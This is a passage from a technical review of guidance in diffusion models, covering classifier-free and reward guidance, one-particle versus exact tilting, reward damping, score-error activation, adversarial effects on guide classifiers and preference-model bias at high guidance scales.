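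These theorems concern very large scales. The explicit bound for the two intervals is uninformative until ln w exceeds 1,024, so evidence at ordinary scales has to come from simulations. In a two-dimensional version with two squares, the samples concentrated on the far side of the class as w rose. The best setting was w = 4, and at larger scales the paths swung out and came back. Experiments with images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern and the same best setting.

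On ImageNet, the sampling paths showed no return swing even at w = 25, which Chidambaram and colleagues attribute to classes that are not cleanly separated. Pixel values did start to leave the valid range as w increased, and w = 5 was the largest scale they tried that kept them within it. As a rule of thumb for such data, they suggest the largest scale that keeps the finished samples in range.

The choice of sampler also affects the result. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a Gaussian example by Bradley and Nakkiran in which guided sampling with fresh noise at each step behaves differently from guided sampling without it. With exact scores and no guidance, the two methods produce the same distribution.

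### Exact and plug-in reward guidance

A reward leads to the same kind of problem. Write X₁ for the finished sample and X_t for the noisy sample at time t, with time now running from 0 for noise to 1 for data. Exact guidance follows the gradient of log h_t, where

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \,\big|\, X_t = x\bigr].$$

Probabilists call this Doob's h-function. The full average takes too much computation, so practical samplers draw k guesses, known as particles, and average over those to get a plug-in estimate. Each guess adds computation, so k is usually small. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the guidance is λ times the gradient of the reward at a single guess.

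Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate what this shortcut does when the base distribution is Gaussian with variance σ² and the reward is −‖x − a‖², which has its maximum at a. On average, the one-particle term points in the same direction as the exact term but is larger:

$$\text{one-particle term} = \bigl(1 + 2\lambda\,\sigma_{1|t}^2\bigr)\times\text{exact term},$$

where σ²₁|ₜ is the variance of the finished sample given the current noisy one. This variance is large at the start of sampling and falls to zero at the end, so most of the excess push comes early.

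The exact term is smaller because it accounts for the spread of finished samples that could still emerge, which a single guess does not. Some of those samples already lie near a, and the exponential gives them most of the weight in the average, so the sampler needs less of a push to end up with the right distribution.

The outcome depends only on the product u = λσ². Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2u/(1 + 2u) of the way to a and multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + 2u). One-particle guidance moves the mean by the fraction

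$$\sqrt{\pi u}\;e^{-u}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt u), \qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{s^2}\,ds,$$

and multiplies the variance by e^(−2u). These formulas give:

| λσ² | Movement of mean, exact | Movement of mean, one particle | Remaining variance, exact | Remaining variance, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 13.5% |
| 2.25 | 82% | 128% | 18% | 1.1% |
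| 4 | 89% | 121% | 11% | 0.03% |

At λσ² = 1, exact tilting moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the optimum and leaves a third of the variance. One-particle guidance moves the mean 8% past the optimum and leaves less than half as much variance as exact tilting.

If the base distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and a = 3 and λ = 1, the exact tilt has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.58. The one-particle sampler produces samples with mean 3.23 and standard deviation 0.37. Its average reward is higher than the tilt's (−0.19 against −1.33), but so is its KL divergence from the base distribution (5.8 nats against 2.2). The sampler therefore scores lower on the objective that the tilt maximizes, reward minus KL/λ (−6.0 against −3.5).

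The reward in this example is the true objective by assumption, and the base distribution is as simple as possible. The output still has a high score, little variety and samples that are improbable under the base model, which are the usual signs of overoptimization. Some of the problems that seem to come from a bad reward at a given λ may therefore come from a sampler that optimizes the reward more strongly than it should at that λ. This mismatch also affects planners guided by predicted returns.

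The calculation assumes a noise schedule that makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise. That schedule requires unlimited noise at the start, so practical samplers use gentler ones. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that under these gentler schedules, even the exact h_t moves the mean too little and leaves the variance too large. This error is in the opposite direction to the earlier one and partly offsets it, but they prove that no gentler schedule makes exact guidance sample the tilt.

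### More particles, a smaller λ, or damping

More particles bring the estimate closer to the exact term, but slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the output with k particles stays within a constant times √(log k) of the output with one. Going from 8 particles to 64 raises this bound by only 41%. The best of k Gaussian draws lies about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean, so extra draws rarely reach the extreme outcomes that dominate the exact average. Because the theorem doesn't specify the constant, the bound matters most when the one-particle output is far from the exact one.

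Reducing λ can't correct both the mean and the variance of a sampler that pushes too hard, because they need different reductions. At λσ² = 1, cutting λ to 55% of its value gives the right variance but moves the mean 77% of the way instead of 67%. Cutting it to 44% gives the right mean but leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%.

Those errors are fairly small. The bigger problem is that real data vary more in some directions than in others, so no single reduction in λ gets the variance right in all of them. In a direction where λσ² = 0.1, λ has to fall to 91% of its nominal value, but where λσ² = 4 it has to fall to 27%.

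Reward damping instead changes λ during sampling. It divides λ by exactly the factor that the one-particle estimate gets wrong. The damped weight λ_t is easiest to write through its reciprocal:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{1}{\lambda} + 2\,\sigma_{1|t}^2, \quad\text{where}\quad \frac{1}{\sigma_{1|t}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \Bigl(\frac{t}{1-t}\Bigr)^2 .$$

For λ = 1 and σ² = 1, the weight starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. This schedule recovers the exact tilt without extra computation if the base distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Like CFG restricted to an interval, it weakens guidance at high noise levels, but it follows from a formula.

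For other distributions, damping is an approximation. It uses one σ for all directions, so it has a milder version of the problem that makes a smaller λ fail. The right σ is unknown for a real image model, and Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune.

### Choosing between distant modes

Damping corrects the push within one cluster of samples, or mode, but it does not help a sampler choose between distant modes. Exact guidance can choose between them, because h_t includes finished samples in every mode and a distant mode with high reward gets exponentially more weight. A few guesses made from the current noisy sample usually land in the mode that sample is already moving toward, so rewards in other modes have almost no influence.

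Dandapanthula and Boffi illustrate this with two equally common modes and a reward of −R on the wrong side and 0 on the correct side. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of the samples in the correct mode, which is 95% for λR = 3. Plug-in guidance puts 50% there, for any λ and any number of particles. This is an extreme case because the reward is flat on each side, so guidance has no gradient to follow.

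Best-of-n sampling, which generates n samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, returns a sample from the high-reward mode with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for n = 4 and 99.9% for n = 10. It supplies the choice between modes that guidance lacks, but it does not sample the tilted distribution, because the share of samples in each mode depends only on n, not on λ. Matching the tilted proportions would require choosing n to suit λR.

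The same failure can leave samples too spread out. In a test with a two-dimensional checkerboard and a reward peaked at one point, the exact tilt had a total variance of 0.46. Samples from plug-in guidance had a total variance of 1.93 with one particle and 1.40 with eight. Strong guidance can therefore be too aggressive within a mode and too weak between modes in the same run.

### Tests on FLUX.1

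FLUX.1, the image model that produced the flat blue picture, behaved similarly in tests. One reward measured the brightness of a circle in the top right relative to the rest of the picture. For a prompt about a welder, ordinary guidance removed the welder to brighten the circle, while damped guidance kept him and still scored highly. With the reward for blue, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance left the fur orange and turned the fox's sweater and the background blue.

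Dandapanthula and Boffi also used ImageReward as the guide. With ordinary guidance, a picture of an archaeologist brushing talismans had no brush, and a request for a split scene produced a single dramatic scene. Damping restored the brush and the split. Across these experiments, they judged damping at least as effective as using eight particles, while requiring an eighth of the computation per step.

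For the choice between modes, the reward came from a vision-language model that checked whether a neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Damping improved this reward slightly, and best-of-n improved it a lot. This suggests that the starting noise largely determines whether the sign is legible.

The image evidence is limited because the tests cover only a handful of prompts, several of the rewards are deliberately crude, and most comparisons within a mode rely on looking at example pictures. The model also ran at its standard guidance setting of 3.5, so the base distribution was already guided. The tests do show that changing the sampler can remove some of the damage without changing λ or the reward. They don't show that a better sampler would prevent the damage from a bad reward at every λ, since even the exact tilt for blueness approaches a plain blue rectangle as λ grows.

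### High dimensions

The proofs of drift to the edge concern one-dimensional data, whereas images have many thousands of dimensions. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, find that the conclusion can reverse in high dimensions. They study two Gaussian classes whose centres move apart in proportion to √d as the number of dimensions d grows. With exact scores and any fixed w, CFG samples the conditional distribution correctly in the limit of large d. The tilted distribution matches the conditional one in this limit, because classes this far apart hardly overlap.

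The size of the error depends on when a sample's class is determined. In high dimensions this happens early, while there is still a lot of noise. Until then, CFG pushes the sample toward the requested class. Afterwards the conditional and unconditional predictions coincide, so guidance has almost no effect, and enough steps remain for the conditional score to undo the earlier push. In low dimensions the class is determined later and the push is not fully undone, so the mean overshoots and the variance is too small. The relative overshoot is of order 1/√d.

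In a 200-dimensional simulation, the spread of samples along the line between the classes stayed at its correct value even at w = 21. In 5 dimensions, it shrank to 0.83 of that value.

Yet real image models do lose variety and oversaturate at high scales, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. The classes may not be well separated. Two similar prompts may differ in only a few features, and then the number of pixels is a poor guide to how far apart their images are. The score may also not be exact. Pavasovic and colleagues note that their theory cannot explain why CFG improves images at all, and they suspect that errors in the learned scores are part of the explanation.

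They also propose a nonlinear version of guidance, power-law CFG. Let s_c and s_u be the conditional and unconditional scores. The guided score is then

$$s_c + \omega\,\|s_c - s_u\|^{\alpha}\,(s_c - s_u).$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary CFG with ω = w − 1. A positive α weakens guidance where the two predictions nearly agree and strengthens it where they differ a lot. In the 5-dimensional simulation at ω = 20, it brought the spread back up to 0.92. On real models, Pavasovic and colleagues used α = 0.9 and report these changes from ordinary CFG:

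| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, ImageNet | 2.29 → 1.93 | 0.751 → 0.780 | 0.582 → 0.631 |
| DiT-XL/2, ImageNet | 2.27 → 2.05 | 0.829 → 0.831 | 0.584 → 0.595 |
| Text-to-image diffusion | 8.58 → 8.11 | 0.661 → 0.670 | 0.569 → 0.553 |
| Text-to-image flow | 5.20 → 4.81 | 0.629 → 0.621 | 0.594 → 0.619 |

FID improved in all four cases, and recall in three. But guidance over a limited interval did slightly better on EDM2-S, with an FID of 1.87. Part of the gain from power-law CFG may have the same source, because its formula concentrates guidance in the middle of sampling, where the two predictions differ most. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because combining the two methods lowered FID further, to 1.73.

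These results support power-law CFG as a practical method more than they support the theory behind it. The theory assumes exact scores, which none of the four models has.

### Errors in the learned score

Guidance can make small errors in a network more harmful. Chidambaram and colleagues show one way this happens, using the same two intervals. Very few noisy training samples lie far from the data, so a network's mistakes there add almost nothing to its average error. Ordinary sampling seldom reaches that region, but a strongly guided sample passes through it on the way out and back.

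They construct score estimates that are exact up to a certain distance and follow a simpler formula beyond it. A guided sample that reaches this distance stops moving and never returns to the data. For any positive limit on average error, some estimates within that limit fail this way once w is large enough. Not every imperfect network necessarily fails this way, and this construction needs ln w to be above 64. But it shows that low training error is weak evidence that a network is accurate where strong guidance takes samples.

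Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, describe a second mechanism, which does not depend on distant regions. They split a score error into a gradient part, which changes the density of the samples, and a remainder, which moves samples without changing the density. For example, if an error rotates every point in a round cloud about the cloud's centre, each point moves but the cloud as a whole looks the same.

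A network with errors of this second kind can still produce correct samples without guidance. But guidance changes the density, and the same errors may alter the new density. If guidance has shifted the cloud away from the centre of rotation, the rotation carries the whole cloud sideways. Luo and colleagues call this activation. CFG also magnifies the errors, since it multiplies the conditional error by w and subtracts w − 1 times the unconditional one.

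To measure the effect, they took a mixture of five Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, where the exact scores are known, and added artificial errors of both kinds. They then compared CFG using the flawed scores with CFG using exact scores at the same w. The KL divergence between the two outputs splits into a part inherited from the gradient errors and a part that guidance activates:

| w | Inherited (nats) | Activated (nats) |
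|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 7.83 |
| 12 | 2.48 | 19.36 |

The inherited part hardly changes, but the activated part grows from a negligible amount at w = 3 to almost 90% of the total at w = 12. A mixture of skewed clusters gave similar results, with 2.78 nats inherited and 18.34 activated at w = 12. Both samplers use the same w, so these figures exclude the error that CFG makes even with exact scores.

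Luo and colleagues chose the size and form of the errors, and the density-preserving part made up roughly a third to a half of the total. The experiment therefore shows how such errors grow with w, but not how large they are in trained networks.

They ran a test on real images using conditional and unconditional models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They approximated each model's score by the gradient of a single function, which ideally removes the second kind of error and keeps the first. The approximation also makes the difference between CFG's two predictions a true gradient, which Ho and Salimans had warned it might not be.

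They sampled at w = 1, 3, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12, starting each filtered image from the same noise as its unfiltered counterpart. At w = 1 the pairs were nearly identical. At 3 and 5, several filtered images had more natural colours and clearer detail. At 7.5 and 10 the unfiltered images were badly distorted, while most of the filtered ones kept recognizable outlines of aeroplanes, cars and animals. At 12 the filtered images still had some saturation and background noise.

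As a control, they applied the filter to purely conditional and purely unconditional sampling, and it made almost no visible difference. This fits the proposed mechanism, since activation requires guidance. But the comparison is only visual, and the fitted function may also have altered the gradient part of the error, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from preventing activation.

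### How hard is exact tilting?

Better estimates and cleaner scores narrow the gap, but whether any efficient sampler can close it depends on the reward. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) studied this question for a sampler with exact scores at every noise level.

Linear rewards are easy. Let λ times the reward be v·x for some fixed vector v, and return to the notation in which √ᾱₜ is the factor that shrinks the clean sample. The score of the tilted and then noised distribution is

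$$\nabla\log p_t^{\text{tilted}}(x) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \nabla\log p_t\!\left(x + \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,v\right).$$

The sampler evaluates the original score at a shifted point and adds a constant. This works for any bounded data distribution and takes no more network evaluations than ordinary sampling. One-particle guidance approximates the shifted score with a straight line, which is accurate when λ is small and gets worse as λ grows.

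A quadratic penalty along a single direction can make sampling the tilted distribution intractable in the worst case. The proof uses the Partition problem, in which each of d whole numbers must be given a plus or minus sign so that the total is zero. For 3, 5 and 8, one solution is 3 + 5 − 8. Suppose the base distribution draws all d signs at random, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the total. A solution gets a reward of 0, and every other choice gets −(d + 5) or less. If a solution exists, solutions make up at least 200/201 of the tilted distribution. A fast, accurate sampler would therefore give a fast way to solve Partition, and with it every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists think no fast algorithm can do this.

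The proof relies on the Partition problem, which is hard only when its numbers are enormous, so the reward it uses is correspondingly steep. It does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the steepness of the reward, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. The result also covers only the worst case, so it is weak evidence about typical images and rewards.

Whether a quadratic reward is tractable depends on its sign. A reward for moving far out along a few directions is tractable, because its exponential equals an average of exponentials of linear functions. The sampler can pick one of these linear functions at random, with the right probabilities, and use the formula above. The quadratic reward in Dandapanthula and Boffi's calculation has the opposite, difficult sign, and its exact tilt has a simple formula only because the base distribution there is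 Gaussian.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the tractable case to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on only a few directions. The running time grows exponentially with the number of those directions but only moderately with the dimension of the data. Like the earlier work, the result requires exact scores, and the effect of score errors is still largely an open question.

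The later paper also measures closeness to the base distribution by Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. KL divergence penalizes making improbable samples more common, while Wasserstein distance penalizes moving samples far. With squared distance as the penalty, the sampler can draw a sample from the base distribution and then move it to the point that best balances reward against distance. Finding that point is a routine optimization problem for concave rewards, which include the intractable penalty above.

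The easier problem has a different solution, though. Moitra and colleagues give an example in which half the samples lie around −2 and half around 2, each group has a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The KL tilt mostly changes the proportions, leaving about 11% of the samples in the left group. With a distance penalty of 0.15, the transport method moves every sample x to 1 + x/2. The right group stays centred on 2, but the left group ends up around 0, almost three standard deviations from either original group. If these were images, the method would have moved half of them off-manifold, even though it used exact scores and the reward it was given.

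## Do strongly guided samples fool the models that guide or grade them?

Strongly guided samples can fool both the models that guide them and the models that grade them, though the evidence is stronger for guides. The calculations so far mostly assumed a correct reward. A real guide is a neural network that makes errors, and guidance follows its gradient for many steps, so the guide can give a high score to an image that lacks what the user requested. A grader does not steer sampling, so sampling does not target its errors, but strong guidance may still produce a kind of image that the grader overrates.

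### Confidence without features

A classifier adds up evidence from the whole image, so many tiny changes can outweigh everything a person would notice. A colour image of 256×256 pixels has 196,608 values, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each value by 0.01 or −0.01 and uses the sum as the log-odds of a class. Moving every value by 0.005 in the helpful direction, a little over one brightness level out of 256, raises the log-odds by 9.8, enough to take the probability of the class from 1% to more than 99%. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the log-odds by only 0.02. The gradient gives the direction that raises the log-odds fastest, whether or not the change makes the image look more like the class. Researchers call an image altered this way to fool a classifier an adversarial example.

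Ordinary training of a classifier does little to prevent this, because its loss depends on the classifier's outputs, not their slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) extends the proof to classifiers for noisy images. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10.

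*Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2023) also shows this problem in guided samples. Its guide classified images of cats, leopards and tigers with high confidence, although their features were distorted or hard to recognize, and one leopard had no proper face. Dinh, Liu and Xu suspect that the gradient for a single class contains noise that the sampler can exploit. They also note that class probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of "leopard" lowers those of "tiger" and "panther", which can suppress features that all three animals share.

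Progressive guidance, the proposed correction, starts with a mixture of gradients from related classes and gradually shifts the weight to the requested class. In the leopard example, "leopard" started with a weight of 0.0022 and "tiger" with 0.0016. The weight on "leopard" rose to 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 at the end, and the finished animal had a recognizable face.

The guide's confidence cannot reveal the problem, so Dinh and colleagues tested the finished images on several classifiers that were not used in sampling. These classifiers identified the requested class in 79.65% of cases with ordinary classifier guidance and 85.04% with progressive guidance, at nearly equal FID. The difference fits the explanation, because an image that exploits one classifier's errors is less likely to mislead several others. But the classifiers could also reject an image because it is a poor picture of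 the class. Dinh and colleagues describe such failures, in which the diffusion model's own prediction outweighed the guidance. The guide had low confidence in those images, so they had not fooled it.

### Guides that learned only from clean images

Standard classifier guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images. Many later methods skip this training and apply an off-the-shelf network to the current estimate of the finished sample. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, tested this with ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and the class "indigo bird". In one failed run, the image contained no indigo bird, yet the classifier's loss was about as low as on real photographs of the species.

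They attribute such failures to misaligned gradients, which lower the guide's loss without moving the image toward the request. They also prove that noise makes these gradients less severe. If a loss never exceeds C in size, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

Doubling the noise halves this limit. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.001 would shrink the ripple described above by a factor of e⁵⁰ but preserve broad shapes. A classifier trained on noisy images has to approximate such an average, so its gradients tend to be smoother. However, the limit becomes useless as σ approaches zero, so even a classifier trained this way may give misaligned gradients near the end of sampling.

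Shen and colleagues examined the gradients directly by starting from random backgrounds and taking 1,000 gradient steps toward a class, without a diffusion model. The classifier trained on noisy data produced images that resembled the requested birds, while the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable.

They also compared the loss of ResNet-50 with that of an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a version trained to resist small misleading changes. The values are averages over 1,000 images:

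| Images | Loss on ResNet-50 | Loss on robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Guide: ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| Guide: ResNet-50 with random augmentation | 5.91 | 5.98 |
| Guide: robust ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |

The differences probably look small because the loss scale is compressed. With 1,000 classes, 5.91 is exactly the lowest possible loss if the code converts the network's outputs into probabilities twice. The loss would then be about 6.91 minus the probability of the correct class. By that formula, the robust classifier's average probability for the correct class would be 98% on real photographs and only 74% on images from ordinary ResNet-50 guidance, while ResNet-50's own average would be close to 100% on both.

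Random augmentation, which averages the gradient over ten altered copies of the guess, would raise the 74% to 93%. The copies differ in position, size and colour, or have parts cut out, so a change that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels loses most of its effect. Shen and colleagues expect some misalignment to remain unless the guide is trained further.

### Adversarially robust guides

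For each noisy image, Kawar and colleagues searched for a small change that made the classifier wrong, then trained the classifier to label the changed image correctly. This makes it harder to raise the classifier's confidence with tiny changes, and its gradients show more of the features that people associate with the class.

On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, the robust guide improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. In a survey on 200 pairs of images, the robust guide's image won the majority in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary guide's in 31.5%. The difference was smaller among the 5,018 individual answers, where 40.4% favored the robust guide, 32.4% favored the ordinary one and the rest were undecided.

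Raising the guidance scale also increases precision and lowers recall, so stronger guidance may explain some of the raters' preference. The robust guide ran at a scale of 1 and the ordinary guide at 0.5, each the best value in its own sweep. We can't tell from these scales which guidance was stronger, because two classifiers can have gradients of different sizes. A comparison at equal recall would be more informative.

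The training also covers only small changes, with a norm of at most 0.5, or about 0.002 per value when spread evenly over the image. Guidance acts over 250 sampling steps and can change an image much more.

### When guide and grader share weaknesses

A grader that resembles the guide may share its errors. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in *GLIDE* with CLIP, the model used to compute the CLIP score. They trained a version of CLIP on noisy images and used it to guide their text-to-image model. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than CFG did, even though a different CLIP model calculated the score.

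Nichol and colleagues suspected that the CLIP-guided images were adversarial examples for the grader, so they asked people to compare them with CFG images. Each method used the guidance scale that raters had preferred in an earlier sweep. The resulting Elo ratings imply that people would choose the CFG image in about 71% of comparisons for realism and 62% for matching the caption.

CLIP guidance still helped, though less than the CLIP score indicated. The same ratings imply that raters would choose its images over unguided ones 69% of the time for matching the caption, but only 52% of the time for realism.

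This result weakens the common precaution of grading images with a different model from the one that guided them. Shen and colleagues guided with one CLIP model and graded with a larger one, to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Their method had the highest CLIP score of the five they compared, at 27.7 against 25.9 for the next best, but a weakness shared by the two CLIP models could still account for some of that lead.

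### Does the charge apply to CFG?

Ho and Salimans proposed CFG partly because it has no separate classifier to attack. They worried that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score simply by producing adversarial examples, since both metrics rely on an image classifier.

"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" argues that CFG is not an adversarial attack on a classifier, because its steps need not follow any classifier's gradient. CFG also improved the metrics that classifier guidance improves, so the paper concludes that a generative model can score well on them without attacking a classifier.

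The argument answers Ho and Salimans's question about classifier guidance, but CFG can still make errors. They acknowledge that CFG's implied classifier isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because it comes from an imperfect generative model. Guidance can also raise some model's confidence for the wrong reasons even when its direction isn't an exact gradient.

Dinh and colleagues' test with separate classifiers gives more direct evidence. The classifiers identified 87.14% of CFG images, 83.31% of images made with an improved form of classifier guidance, and 86.60% of images made with that form plus progressive guidance. All three methods had an FID between 3.90 and 3.96. CFG therefore seems less prone to the adversarial effect at these settings, but the test provides little evidence about the far higher scales that text-to-image users often choose.

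### Preference models at high guidance scales

Text-to-image researchers now often use preference models such as ImageReward to compare guidance methods. *Guidance Matters* (2026) argues that these graders favour high guidance scales even after the images have visibly deteriorated. Its main example is "An astronaut riding a horse", generated with Stable Diffusion XL. HPS v2, a widely used preference model, gave these ratings:

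| w | HPS v2 rating |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The total rise is about 1.1 points. Across 100 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic collection, the best of eight alternative guidance methods beat ordinary CFG by only 0.8 points on average, so a change of scale could be mistaken for a better method.

Between w = 5.5 and w = 20, ImageReward and the CLIP score also tended to rise. The exceptions were AES, an aesthetic predictor that receives the image but not the prompt, and PickScore, another preference model. But the evidence on PickScore is mixed, and the paper later lists it among the graders that high scales affect.

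The effect also depends on the image model and the sampler, since ImageReward scores fell steeply above w = 4 in the short Stable Diffusion 3.5 runs by Jin and colleagues.

### The effective guidance scale

To compare methods fairly, *Guidance Matters* estimates how much ordinary CFG each one contains. Let Δε be the conditional noise prediction minus the unconditional one, and let ε̂* be the prediction that another method uses. The effective guidance scale is

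$$w_e = \frac{\langle \hat\epsilon^* - \hat\epsilon(x_t),\,\Delta\epsilon\rangle}{\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2},$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Suppose Δε = (2, 0) and the other method moves the unconditional prediction by (16, 3). Its effective scale is 8, because 8 × (2, 0) accounts for the 16. The remaining (0, 3) is something that CFG could not produce at any scale.

The method's effective scale is the average of w_e over all sampling steps. A second set of images then uses ordinary CFG at that scale. These are the results on Stable Diffusion XL for the Pick-a-Pic prompts, where a win means that HPS v2 rates the method's image above the CFG image for the same prompt:

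| Method | Effective scale | Wins against CFG at w = 5.5 | Wins against matched CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 90% | 74% |
| CFG++ | 8.91 | 82% | 68% |
| SAG | 8.14 | 75% | 59% |
| TDG | 8.27 | 62% | 48% |
| PAG | 5.98 | 61% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.10 | 60% | 56% |
| FreeU | 7.47 | 52% | 42% |
| APG | 15.05 | 20% | 20% |

Matching the effective scale removes much of the advantage of several methods. Z-Sampling and CFG++ still have a clear lead, so a higher effective scale does not fully explain it.

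With 100 prompts, chance can move a win rate by several percentage points. PAG loses 13 points even though matching raises the CFG scale by less than 0.5. On 3,200 prompts, PAG's win rate falls only from 68% to 65%, while Z-Sampling's falls from 91% to 72%. The large drops for methods with high effective scales are therefore more convincing than the exact figures in the table.

A single average also matches samplers only roughly, because two samplers with the same effective scale may apply guidance at different noise levels, and guidance does most of its harm at high noise levels.

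### The case of TDG

The paper introduces one of the eight methods, transcendent diffusion guidance (TDG), to show how easily a method can gain from the bias. TDG randomly replaces half the tokens in the prompt with empty ones and makes a third noise prediction from this weakened prompt. It then pushes the sample away from both this prediction and the unconditional one.

Its settings explain much of the result. The part of the formula that is ordinary CFG has a multiplier of

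$$5.5 \times 1.8 \times \frac{2.6}{3.6} = 7.15,$$

already higher than the baseline's 5.5. The weakened prompt brings the effective scale to about 8.3. The values 1.8 and 2.6 came from a search for the settings with the highest HPS v2 win rate against ordinary CFG. TDG duly won 62% of those comparisons but only 48% against matched CFG. On the larger prompt set, it fell from 67% to 47%.

This is good evidence that TDG's advantage on HPS v2 comes mainly from its higher effective scale, but weaker evidence that TDG does nothing useful. The main text says TDG does not work in practice, although the appendix presents it as a real improvement in generation quality. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, TDG scored 58.3%, matched CFG 57.2% and ordinary CFG 55.8%.

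### Why APG wins only 20%

APG, which shrinks the part of guidance responsible for excess contrast, has the lowest HPS v2 win rate of the eight methods. *Guidance Matters* attributes this to graders giving higher scores to the saturation that APG removes. On AES, which does not favor high guidance scales, APG won 56% of comparisons against ordinary CFG.

A test that altered the saturation of 20 real photographs, leaving their content unchanged, supports the link with colour. HPS v2 and ImageReward ratings each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20.

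Other numbers for APG are harder to explain. Its average HPS v2 rating on the Pick-a-Pic prompts is 28.70, higher than ordinary CFG's 28.51, although it reportedly wins only 20% of the comparisons. Both figures can be right only if APG wins by much larger margins than it loses by. The ImageReward results conflict in the same way, so an inconsistency in the settings or the reporting is more likely. On the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, APG's win rate rose from 11% against ordinary CFG to 31% against CFG at a matched scale of about 11. A grader that simply favoured high scales should have made the second comparison harder for APG. The 20% win rate alone is therefore weak evidence for a saturation bias.

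### Do people disagree with these ratings?

*Guidance Matters* reports no human study. Its claim that quality falls at high scales rests on inspection of example images, supported by AES, FID and the Inception Score. FID can worsen while individual pictures still look good, and here it did not worsen steadily as the scale rose. On captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, FID was 13.56 at w = 5.5, 16.07 at about 9 and 14.21 at about 11.

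Some of the higher ratings may be deserved, because strong guidance can make images follow their prompts better. On GenEval, all eight matched CFG runs scored above ordinary CFG. People may also like vivid colours, which the paper suggests as a reason for the bias. A preference model that learned this taste correctly would still predict people's choices, even if the pictures looked less realistic.

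GLIDE provides limited evidence that people prefer more guidance than FID would suggest. Its raters liked CFG best at w = 3, whereas FID was best at w = 1.5. This doesn't show whether people would choose w = 20 on a newer model. To show that HPS v2 is wrong at high scales, researchers would have to ask people to compare the same images that it scored.

CFG never follows the gradient of HPS v2, so high guidance would not be an attack on the grader even if people disagreed with its scores. High guidance increases saturation, which the grader already rewards, and the link between saturation and ratings also exists for real photographs. By contrast, a sampler that follows a guide's gradient can attack that guide by finding errors that another model may not share.

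The two problems therefore need different checks. An independent classifier can often detect when samples have fooled the guide, as it did for ResNet-50. Replacing one preference model with another is less useful if both learned the same preferences. With HPS v3, a newer version, TDG's win rate still fell from 59% to 49% after matching.

Developers can also exploit a grader indirectly by keeping the settings it scores highest, as the search for TDG's settings did. This matters because these graders are still in use. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026), which trains a network to set the guidance during sampling, measures human preference with HPS v2 and PickScore.

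## What happens when planners and policies are pushed toward higher returns?

Pushing a planner or policy toward higher returns usually raises the return it achieves at first. Past some point the achieved return levels off or falls, in the worst cases to the level of random behaviour. Researchers can measure achieved return more directly than image quality, because a simulator can run the plan or policy and add up the reward. Most of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. D4RL, the usual benchmark, scales scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one.

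### How Diffuser uses a return predictor

Planning with learned models had an overoptimization problem before diffusion models were used for it. The usual approach is to train a model of how the environment responds to actions, then run an optimizer on it, which finds plans that exploit the model's errors. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, note that these plans often look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. Their planner, Diffuser, instead generates a whole plan by denoising a table in which each column holds the state and action at one time step.

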